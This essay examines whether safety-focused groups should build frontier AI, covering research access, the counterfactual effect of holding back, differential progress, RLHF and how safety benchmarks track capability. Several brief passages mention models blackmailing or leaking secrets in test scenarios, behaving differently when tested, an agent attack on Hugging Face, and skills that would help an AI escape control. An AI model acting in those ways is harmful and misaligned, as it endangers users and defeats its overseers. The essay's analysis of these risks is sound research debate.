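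Nate Soares, who led MIRI when it was looking for an alternative to deep learning, doesn't claim to know whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than competitors. But he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who does so has a greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". He says that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. A public platform is a reason to be at the frontier only if the person who has it is willing to use it, and a chief executive answering such a question has to consider customers, investors and employees.

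Researchers can also be heard without building a frontier model. AISI says the cyber abilities of the two April models prompted international warnings, and governments have given Bengio's LawZero hundreds of millions of dollars. The warnings and the funding both depend on expertise that people take seriously, which comes partly from studying models that others have built.

### Whether to take a safety job at a frontier company

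For most people, premise 2 bears on whether to take a job at a frontier company. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about the leading companies as of summer 2024, says that some roles there might be among the best for reducing risk, because these companies do a lot of the important safety, governance and security work. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by a researcher about to join a frontier company's safety team, adds that insiders see how companies design and release their models, so they can better predict what will happen next.

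Opponents of taking safety jobs at frontier companies think that the employer's incentives will decide how the research is used. The company needs a better product every few months, so it quickly uses safety research that also improves the product and gives less support to research that might justify a delay. Researchers can end up working on capabilities without any manager ordering them to. Opponents also doubt that a junior employee could raise the alarm at the right moment, since companies reserve the most sensitive information for senior staff and will probably keep it from anyone known to have blown the whistle.

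People inside a company may not notice that their views are changing. Zarkesh says he realised only after leaving how much motivated reasoning had shaped his judgement, and that a bias is harder to see when clever, well-meaning colleagues share it. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this risk in 2023, when it wrote that it expected rapid progress but that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

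Those who want to keep good relations with AI companies fear that hostility would hurt safety researchers more than it helped them. The companies pay for safety teams, give them the newest models and sometimes adopt their proposals. A campaign to shame the industry would do the most damage to the companies whose employees care about safety, and would help their less careful rivals. Many AI researchers are neutral or friendly towards safety work, and such a campaign could turn them against it.

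That is a good argument against attacking the companies, but a person can turn down a job without attacking anyone. The two camps also tend to have different jobs in mind. Zarkesh began at Anthropic by using reinforcement learning to train models to operate computers, which makes them more capable whatever the researcher's motives. Someone who protects model weights from theft, or looks for signs of deception in a finished model, does less to speed the company up. The case for taking a job is strongest when the work needs inside access and has little commercial use, and the researcher is free to publish unwelcome results. It is much weaker when an outsider could do the same work.

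### Access without building

The argument that safety research requires frontier models mostly supports giving researchers access to them, which doesn't require the researchers or their employers to build them. The argument also applies to the best model that exists today. Justifying a better one would require showing that what researchers learn from it about safety will outweigh the danger it adds.

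Access comes in different depths. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes four kinds:

- With black-box access, an outsider can send inputs to a model and analyse its outputs.
- Gray-box access adds part of what happens inside the model.
- White-box access covers the model's architecture, all its weights and its activations, which are the values inside the network as it processes an input.
- Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as source code, training data and the company's own test results.

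The depth of access matters because a model can give good answers in tests and still behave badly elsewhere. Researchers with white-box access can look for the causes of an answer, and can retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Outsiders already have this kind of access to open-weight models. With the newest closed models, they often have only black-box access, which each company grants at its own discretion. The exceptions include the British and American government institutes and the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that limited access makes outside tests less rigorous and their results less certain. It suggests that white-box access might be suitable for models whose abilities have increased sharply, or when the decision to release a model depends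 on the tests.

*Position* proposes a way to help many more researchers. Any company that releases a frontier model would also have to publish a much smaller "analog," distilled from the large model and trained on the same data with the same objectives. Outsiders could study the small model freely, and the company could apply their findings to the large one. This would work only for problems that appear in both models. Companies would also object that the small model gives rivals clues about their training methods.

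Even with deep access to a model, an outsider who wants to know whether a change in pretraining makes models more honest needs the computing power to train one, or a company willing to run the experiment. Anthropic argued in 2023 that, besides doing research, someone has to build an organisation that knows how to put the latest safety findings into real systems quickly. Outside evaluators also can't make a company fix the flaws they report.

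Voluntary access is also fragile, because it depends on which companies build frontier models. Anthropic has begun to host outside evaluators with access like an employee's, but if the more careful companies left the frontier, researchers would need permission from the ones that remained. With a legal right of access and public money for computing power, outsiders could do most of the safety research that needs frontier models without training any themselves. But only a company that sells frontier models can show its rivals that a careful company can survive in the market.

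## Whether the frontier advances anyway if one group holds back

Premise 3 is that the frontier would advance almost as fast if any one group held back. Testing it means comparing what happens if a group goes ahead with what happens if it holds back. The difference is the group's counterfactual effect. Only one of the two ever happens, so every figure for this effect is an estimate.

The effect has four parts:

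- **The work itself.** A group that holds back takes its own researchers and computing power away from the frontier.
- **Replacement.** Rivals hire some of the people who leave, rent the chips and win the customers.
- **Ideas.** Rivals learn from a group's papers, products and former employees, so they also slow down a little when it stops.
- **Investment and rivalry.** A visible advance persuades investors and competitors to spend more, and they may spend less if nobody shows them one.

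People who say that somebody else will do it anyway mean that other groups would do the work if one group held back. This makes a group's effect on progress smaller than its output suggests, but its advances also spread ideas and provoke rivals to compete, which makes its effect larger.

### What a tenth of the effort is worth

Suppose a group supplies 10% of all research effort, and the whole field would reach some milestone in 24 months. If progress were proportional to effort, the field would need 26.7 months without the group. Economists usually expect a shorter delay, because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), doubling the effort therefore less than doubles the rate of progress.

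A common model makes the speed of progress proportional to effort raised to a power, λ, between 0 and 1. This exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in speed when effort changes by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of this type.

If λ is 0.3, losing a tenth of the effort leaves the field at 0.9^0.3, or about 97%, of its former speed. The milestone then takes 24.8 months, a delay of about three weeks. More generally, if a share *s* of the effort disappears:

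delay = 24 × [(1 − *s*)^(−λ) − 1] months

The formula still works if each advance makes the next one easier or harder, as long as the lost effort always slows progress by the same percentage. It overstates the delay if something else, such as computing power, is growing quickly.

The exponent of 0.3 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Exponent (λ) | Delay if 10% of effort stops | Delay if a third stops | Delay if half stops |
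|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 months | 1.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 0.3 | 0.8 months | 3.1 months | 5.5 months |
| 0.5 | 1.3 months | 5.4 months | 9.9 months |
| 0.7 | 1.8 months | 7.9 months | 15 months |
| 1.0 | 2.7 months | 12 months | 24 months |

Research on other fields doesn't settle which row is right. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined earlier estimates of the duplication effect because these varied too much to judge its size. In AI, the available estimates of what research effort achieves come from years when computing power was also growing fast, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from that growth.

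Researchers' opinions offer mild support for a low exponent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents estimated how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of any one of five inputs. They thought that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have mattered least, and that halving the fall in computing costs would have mattered most. But they thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, and some had probably misunderstood the question, since many answered 0% or 100%.

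An informal estimate from early 2023 is close to the worked example. A researcher who had done early work on training models from human feedback made it in a comment on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. The researcher guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by perhaps 3%, because of crowding and because computing power matters so much. That implies an exponent of 0.31. The researcher called this a rough argument to be checked against the facts of each case, so the match with 0.3 isn't independent evidence.

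A company's share of the research effort also depends on its chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research effort as a combination of labour and computing power. A company that left the frontier would at first withdraw both, but its rivals would probably rent its chips and hire many of its staff.

Replacement and rivalry can change the result as much as the exponent does. If λ stays at 0.3 and rivals take over half of the group's work, the field loses only 5% of its effort, and the delay falls from three weeks to 11 days. Suppose instead that nobody replaces the group, but its releases had been provoking rivals to put in 20% more effort. Without those releases, the rivals' contribution drops from 90 to 75, so the field loses a quarter of its effort and the milestone slips by about nine weeks. Both examples use invented figures. Holding back briefly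 has much less effect than leaving for good. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

### Claude and ChatGPT in 2022

Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, by spring 2022 but kept it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

By not releasing Claude at once, Anthropic delayed the public's access to such a chatbot by at most about half a year, because OpenAI then released ChatGPT. The true effect may have been smaller, since Anthropic was little known and its release might not have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT, which OpenAI let anyone use for free.

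Anthropic also gave up publicity by holding back. The researcher who made the 3% estimate praised it for using a very similar chatbot in its research while attracting almost no attention, even though the company believed demonstrations would help it raise money. But Anthropic recovered, and Claude led the field in 2026. The case supports premise 3, since a similar product appeared within months anyway. It also gives less reason to fear that a company will permanently lose its place by holding back for a few months.

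A rush of competing products followed ChatGPT's release. Grace and colleagues list GPT-4, Google's Bard, Bing's AI chat and the first two public versions of Claude among the next year's launches. Another commenter on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* thought that ChatGPT was making Google much more competitive and drawing many billions of dollars into rival projects. Expert forecasts also changed. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, that date had moved to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

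This evidence does not isolate the effect of ChatGPT, because GPT-4 was a large technical advance in the same period and competitors may already have been preparing products. Still, the sequence fits the idea that a visible success attracts money and rivals, which is the part of the counterfactual effect that the 10% calculation leaves out.

Another company could certainly have supplied the technology, since Anthropic had something very similar. It is less clear that another company would have released it and caused the same rush. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the interview that outside developers had been able to use the underlying model for about ten months. OpenAI kept telling them that people wanted to talk to such models, but nobody quite built the product.

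*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that people who assume others will soon do the same work treat AI as an efficient market, in which someone seizes every opportunity. Markets come close to that only when well-informed people compete heavily. The ten months without a popular chatbot look like a good example of a missed opportunity. But according to another comment on the interview, OpenAI had long forbidden most interesting uses of chatbots, so its rules may partly explain why developers were slow.

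OpenAI probably brought the commercial rush forward by months, possibly more than a year, because the other company known to have a similar chatbot had chosen not to release it. A single release would matter less today because three American companies are within months of each other, and none is likely to leave such an obvious product unbuilt for ten months.

Some contributions are hard to replace because competitors don't yet believe in the ideas behind them. In the same discussion, the researcher who made the 3% estimate argued that people concerned about safety had sped up AI mainly through GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI trained before ChatGPT. The field had kept preferring clever ideas to paying for bigger networks, and GPT-3 changed this sooner than other groups would have. Every leading company now believes in scale, so a group would need another unpopular insight to have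 that much influence again.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

A group might justify going ahead by saying it knows that holding back would make only a tiny difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, which also appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He describes a scientist considering a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that somebody else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover finds this argument hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, even though a hired killer or a torturer could use it too.

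Glover distinguishes "it makes hardly any difference" from "it makes no difference at all". He answers the first with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later the bandits return with moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers still have no lunch. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, points out that each bandit still takes 100 beans, which is one person's meal.

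Under what Glover calls the principle of divisibility, if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. The principle applies to a laboratory that brings a dangerous milestone forward by three weeks. Three weeks is little compared with two years, but everybody in the world loses that much time to prepare.

Divisibility gives the weapons scientist no reason to refuse, because the country gets the same weapons whether he accepts or not. Glover recommends looking at side effects. The scientist could instead do useful research that his replacement might never have done. Refusing on principle makes the work slightly less respectable among his colleagues and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. One refusal may also encourage others, in what Glover calls a spiral. If the scientist takes the job and plans to work slowly, he has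 to deceive his employer for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

These side effects aren't always enough reason to refuse. Glover allows that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept the job. He also has little patience with people who refuse only to avoid being personally involved, when others suffer as a result.

Derek Parfit took the argument about small effects further in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*. He imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that turns a switch once on every victim's machine. A single turn makes no noticeable difference to anyone's pain, but a thousand turns cause agony. Parfit argues that every torturer acts very wrongly. AI companies are more like the fishermen in another of his examples. Each fisherman catches a few more fish by not holding back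 and barely affects any other fisherman, but when none of them holds back, the stocks collapse and they can't feed their families.

The earlier calculation has the same structure. If ten equal groups made up the whole field, each could truthfully say that its departure would delay the milestone by only three weeks. Ten such delays total less than eight months. But if nine groups left, the milestone would take about four years instead of two, and if all ten left, it would never arrive. Adding up the separate delays therefore badly underestimates the groups' combined effect.

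Parfit at first thought that an act that harmed nobody by itself could be wrong because it belonged to a set of acts that together do harm. Parfit (1988) retracted this view in a draft paper, *What We Together Do*, writing, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He says there that people, when deciding what to do, should choose the act with the best expected effects, weighting each possible effect by its probability.

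The change in Parfit's view matters when a rival would probably have made the same advance. On his earlier view, two gunmen who shoot someone at the same moment both act wrongly, although either shot alone would have killed. A laboratory could be at fault in the same way for an advance that its rivals would have made the same week. On his later view, the answer depends on how sure the laboratory could reasonably be about its rivals. If there was a one-in-five chance that they would have needed another year, the laboratory brought the advance forward by an expected 2.4 months. A laboratory can rarely be certain that a rival would have acted as soon as it did, so the expected harm is seldom zero.

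A careful company's best reply is that small benefits count too. Suppose each lost month of preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A group that brings the milestone forward by three weeks then adds just under 0.08 points. It would more than make up for this if its safeguards, discoveries or example lowered the chance by 0.1 points. If the group also provokes its rivals, as in the earlier example, it adds about 0.2 points, and a 0.1-point reduction is no longer enough.

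A company that discounts the harms of its work because competitors would do the same work anyway has to apply the same test to the benefits. If a competitor would have made the same safety discovery a month later, the company deserves credit only for making it a month sooner. People who believe their capabilities work is easily replaceable but their safety work isn't should be able to explain the difference. Sometimes they can, because many more people work on making models more capable than on making them safe.

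### Soares's request

In 2023, Nate Soares of MIRI asked people who were deliberately advancing AI capabilities to stop. He considered the work highly antisocial because he expected everyone to die if anybody built general AI before understanding it. He made an exception for alignment researchers whose work occasionally helps capabilities as a side effect. He thinks humanity must build such AI eventually, so he didn't want the work to stop forever. In the meantime, he suggested, people could study how modern systems work, ideally with others who promised not to use what they learned to advance the frontier.

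Some readers of the post doubted that a request could achieve anything, and one asked what the point was, given that China exists. But partial compliance could still have an effect. If a third of the world's research effort stopped and nobody replaced it, an exponent of 0.3 would give a delay of about three months. Another reader thought the exception for alignment research ruined the request, because hardly anyone who reads it will think they are doing harm. A third reader agreed that the exception gave people an easy excuse, but still expected the request to have some effect.

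Someone looking for work asked whether it would be wrong to build web pages for OpenAI or to work for a hedge fund that invests in AI. One answer was that people should build applications of existing AI instead of working on the frontier, and should not do even web or infrastructure work for a company that is advancing capabilities. That advice gives less weight to replacement than premise 3 does, since a web developer is among the easiest employees to replace.

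In a related discussion, a commenter argued that the researchers who worry most should stay. The commenter thought that a bright doctoral student who left the field would barely delay advanced AI, and that even OpenAI's departure would have only a small effect. If the most worried 20% of capabilities researchers left, the commenter estimated, progress would slow by 5–10%, which corresponds to progress scaling with the number of researchers raised to a power between about 0.2 and 0.5. The people who remained would be those least interested in safety, with no worried colleagues to tell them when to be careful. Another participant replied that most individuals have almost no effect on alignment either, and that someone with little influence can still choose its direction.

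The exponent can't capture this worry about who leaves, because it treats all research effort as alike. Events since then give some support to both sides. Many worried people stayed and were there to sign the July 2026 statement on pacing, but the companies had kept racing for three years while employing them.

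## Whether safety research can advance without speeding up capabilities

Researchers who have little influence over the field's overall pace can still choose which parts of it to speed up. If safety work moves faster while capabilities research continues at the same pace, people will be better prepared when dangerous systems arrive, and nobody has to agree to slow down. But a lot of safety research also makes AI more capable or easier to sell.

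### Differential progress

Differential progress means speeding up protective work relative to dangerous work, instead of changing the speed of everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Superintelligence*. *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* summarises it as accelerating progress that reduces risk and slowing progress that increases it. The practice is much older than the name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg points to the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who spread knowledge of how to defend cities, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical.

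In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turn the idea into advice for governments, companies and funders. They argue that the order in which technologies arrive matters because some reduce the risks of others or can safely replace them. Their example is low-emission technology, which governments have deliberately pushed ahead of higher-emission alternatives.

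An AI research project helps if it brings adequate safety closer by more than it brings dangerous capability closer. Suppose dangerous AI is 36 months away and adequate safety is 48 months away. For 12 months, dangerous systems would exist that nobody knows how to make safe. A project that brings safety forward by four months and danger by one cuts that gap to nine months. A project that brings safety forward by two months and danger by five widens it to 15 months, which leaves the world worse off even though the project produces real safety knowledge.

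The test gets more complicated if safety researchers need better models to work on, as Anthropic argues. Each month by which capability arrives sooner then also brings safety forward by some fraction of a month, *k*. A project that directly brings safety forward by *s* months and capability by *d* months helps if

*s* > (1 − *k*) × *d*

If *k* is 0.5, the second project would have to bring safety forward by more than 2.5 months, so it still fails. If *k* is 0.7, the threshold drops to 1.5 months, and the project passes. Nobody has measured *k*, and people who disagree about whether to accelerate are often disagreeing about its size.

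### Why the two are hard to separate

Capability can mean what a system is able to do, or what people can get done with it. Safety research often improves the second. Few people would buy a household robot that cleans well but sometimes smashes the furniture. Fixing that fault makes the robot safer and also creates a market for it, and the income can pay for the development of a more powerful robot.

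Solving some safety problems requires more capable systems. A system that has to infer what people want by observing their behaviour needs a good understanding of human psychology. If researchers find a way to supervise a model on tasks that people can't judge, they can use the same method to train it to do those tasks better.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed case. Researchers developed it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful without being rude. It has three steps:

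1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, *r*. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). If A scores one point more than B, the probability is 73%.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

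Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, did not expect it to be enough for very capable systems, because people would struggle to judge what those systems did. He wanted a working version so that researchers could build better methods on it, such as debate between models.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also turned out to be good for business. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. RLHF makes it more likely to answer, and to refuse requests when answering would embarrass its developer. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

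People still disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. One critic told Christiano RLHF was almost the only important difference from GPT-3. Christiano thought the free chat window and a stronger underlying model mattered more, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023 and had apparently not had RLHF. Another participant thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. Christiano guessed that the ChatGPT release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to 16 weeks. Both guesses are for the whole release, so the share due to RLHF is smaller.

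Christiano's main defence was that companies would have developed RLHF, or some cruder substitute, as soon as it mattered to their sales. He also thought that holding it back would create a capability overhang, a stock of unused abilities in existing models, so people would underestimate AI for longer and then face a more sudden jump. Having RLHF also let researchers start on harder problems sooner.

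He later conceded a good deal on that last point. He had expected the follow-up methods to work on models roughly a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF. By the test above, RLHF advanced capabilities early, but much of the expected safety benefit could not come until models were larger.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* adds that small early advances compound, so a discovery that looks minor today could bring catastrophe much closer. Commenters objected to the mathematics, and they were right for steady exponential growth. If capability doubles every 12 months, a discovery that raises it by 6% brings every later milestone forward by 12 × ln(1.06)/ln(2) ≈ 1 month. The shift is the same whether the discovery comes one year or five years before dangerous AI.

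Compounding does matter if growth is faster than exponential, which is more plausible once AI does much of the research. Suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, so that capability grows without limit as some finite date approaches. A 6% gain in capability then shortens the time left until that date by about 5.7%. That is 3.4 months if the date is five years away, but three weeks if it is one year away.

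Both calculations assume that nobody else would have made the discovery. If a rival would have made it six months later, and nobody uses the head start to build anything further, then later milestones in the exponential model arrive no sooner. Christiano's defence depends on something like this second scenario. The reply argues that researchers can rarely be sure they are in it and have strong incentives to believe they are, since capabilities work brings money and prestige. Anyone who advances capabilities for the sake of safety should therefore, it argues, provide overwhelming evidence. One commenter who had worked on two safety teams reported the opposite pressure, because colleagues there disapproved of capabilities work.

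### What safety benchmarks measure

If more capable models automatically did better on safety tests, a company could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how often this was possible. It combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. The paper then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

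| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
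| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The table includes QuALITY because researchers had used it to study how people could supervise stronger models.

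Whether calibration appears to improve with capabilities can depend on how it is measured. When a well-calibrated model says it is 70% sure, it is right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another does so with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, only because the second is right more often. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and results on the Brier score, but only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

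These correlations show that more capable models score better on some safety tests. They don't show the reverse, that safety research speeds up capabilities. They are more useful for choosing problems. If a fault disappears as models improve, safety researchers can leave it to the people improving them.

Later studies partly confirm the result. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. More capable models tended to score lower on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024. The accuracy score of BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for a new model, behaved more like a test of reasoning than a test of bias.

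Refusal is an exception. Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found the same trade-off in a larger group of models. They needed three separate qualities to explain most of the differences on eight safety benchmarks: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context. A single safety score would therefore hide many of these differences.

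Safety scores from tests of models acting as agents appear even less related to general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between the two. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared about 20 models. Those with more knowledge completed more ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but behaved less safely in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they added newer models, and the samples are too small to establish whether it is real. But models from different developers differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar, so developers' choices probably affect safety.

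More capable models don't reliably behave better, so safety researchers have separate work to do. That work can still speed up capabilities, because companies will find it easier to sell agents that don't leak their customers' secrets.

### Speeding up the capabilities that safety needs

AI systems now do a growing share of research, and some safety researchers want to speed up progress on the AI skills their field needs. Companies train models heavily on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. Alignment research also needs good judgement on vague questions with no answer key, such as whether an argument about future systems is sound. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny expect people to hand over safety research to AI, and think it would be safer to do so while models are less capable, which would mean models need these skills early. Wei Dai suggests improving AI's grasp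 of strategy, partly so that it can help arrange a pause, but warns that this could also make things worse.

In 2026 an opponent of such plans argued on LessWrong that the same weaknesses hold back ordinary AI research. Asking a model to think step by step once looked like a harmless way to improve its reasoning, but it later helped inspire a new generation of reasoning models. The opponent also thought trust would be a bigger obstacle than skill, because a brilliant AI alignment researcher is little use if nobody knows whether it is honest. Some safety work also mainly needs time. Smarter AI wouldn't get a bill through Congress much faster, but faster AI progress would leave the bill's supporters less time to pass it.

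A researcher who works on improving models' philosophical reasoning defended the idea in the comments by analogy to Ainu, a language with very few speakers. An Ainu speaker could make a model much better at Ainu without making it better at ethics or mathematics. Similarly, recordings of philosophers' discussions could improve a model's philosophy and do little for its engineering. Capabilities researchers had told this commenter that such data wouldn't help much because it was too far from what customers use models for. Another commenter doubted that a model as good as a human philosopher would discover the next important network design.

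The opponent pointed out that two of the supporters' claims may conflict. Supporters say that these skills are easy to improve because companies neglect them, but also that outsiders can't speed up capabilities because companies have already made all the easy gains. Both can be true if philosophy and AI engineering are different skills. In that case, narrow training data is a better choice than new training methods, because companies can apply a method that works for philosophy to other subjects. The commenter who defended the idea worried more about skills that help an AI to escape control, such as finding flaws in safeguards. Companies aren't trying to train those, so a safety project could be the first to create them.

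### Whether partial safety makes later failures worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can do harm by postponing failure. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and a fall that would have broken a few bones may kill her. The argument for AI has four premises:

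1. A serious safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome.
3. With safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The third premise is plausible for measures that remove small, visible faults, because these let a company sell its product and build a stronger one. The first two are easier to examine with numbers. Suppose each generation of AI can do twice as much damage as the one before, starting at 1 unit, and the first failure ends development. The table gives the expected damage if the dangerous period lasts for 5, 6 or 10 generations, after which AI is safe. (All the figures are invented.)

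| Chance of failure in each generation | 5 generations | 6 generations | 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 4.1 | 44.5 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9.4 |

Cutting the chance of failure from 50% to 10% slightly reduces the expected damage over five generations, but makes it almost nine times worse over ten. Even a 1% chance of failure leads to more expected damage over ten generations than a 50% chance. The argument therefore depends on damage growing quickly for a long time while safety stays imperfect, not on failure being certain. It doesn't hold if safety improves fast enough or the dangerous period is short.

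Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up with danger. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people at some point, that near-perfect control is much harder than causing damage, and that even if safety keeps pace on average, it will sometimes fall behind. These are good reasons for pessimism about very powerful systems, though they are arguments rather than measurements.

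The argument is weaker in assuming that the first failure is the one that matters. A climber's fall ends the climb, but AI companies may carry on after an accident. If they do, preventing a small failure saves lives but leaves the later danger much as it was. Cappelen and colleagues themselves give the example of a terrorist who is going to destroy a village, a town and a city. Saving the village is right even though it makes the first attack larger. They reply that losing the village might lead people to protect the town. Their conclusion about AI therefore depends on small disasters frightening people into stopping. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face didn't stop development, but it was far too small to be a fair test.

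They also accept that some measures both prevent accidents and limit the damage when one happens. This is a reason to prefer safeguards that would still work on stronger systems, or that would contain an accident, over quick fixes that only make today's product fit to sell.

### What a group can choose

The easiest change for a research group is to choose different topics. Ren and colleagues recommend problems that will remain or get worse as models grow, and ask anyone who proposes a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. Very theoretical work is also less likely to duplicate what companies would do anyway, because no single company gains much from paying for it. The drawback is that researchers get less feedback from experiments and may spend years on a problem that turns out not to matter. They may also find it harder to get funding and access to large models.

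A group can also withhold its results or publish them later. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* reports that for a few years only a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about step-by-step prompting, and that companies began to train models for it after it became public. A commenter questioned how much this slowed progress. Secrecy delays others by at most the time they need to make the same discovery. If a rival is three months behind, holding a paper back for a year gains only three months. Meanwhile, other safety researchers can't use the result or find its mistakes, as happened with MIRI's private research, and the authors get no credit. A group can publish a safety finding without the method behind it, but even a vague description may be enough for a competent rival to work out the method. The opponent on LessWrong therefore advises researchers to decide before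 they start how they will handle a dangerous result.

Moving staff from capabilities to safety, as Anthropic has done, slows capabilities research and speeds up safety research. Suppose a field has 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and 100 people move from capabilities to safety. With the exponent of 0.3 used earlier, dangerous capability that was 24 months away arrives about a month later. Adequate safety that was 36 months away arrives about seven months sooner, because the number of safety researchers has doubled. The calculation assumes that the people who move are as good at safety research as those already doing it, which may take months of retraining. It also assumes that nobody fills their old jobs. A company that keeps those jobs empty will release its next model later, and may lose customers to rivals that haven't moved anyone.

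## What faster progress costs and what delay costs

A company that releases its next model late may lose customers, and the delay may also affect other people. If the model would have helped to cure a disease, some patients will die before the cure arrives, but if it would have been dangerous, the delay gives people longer to prepare. Premise 4, that moving faster does not add more risk than it removes, depends on which of these effects is larger.

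### Two kinds of risk

More capable AI could cause a catastrophe in two ways. Each time developers train a stronger system, it could behave dangerously in ways nobody predicted. Nick Bostrom called this step risk. The system could also do harm at any time while people run it without knowing how to keep it safe, which Bostrom called state risk.

A hazard rate is the chance per month of disaster, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up, and if the total hazard is *H*, the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−*H*).

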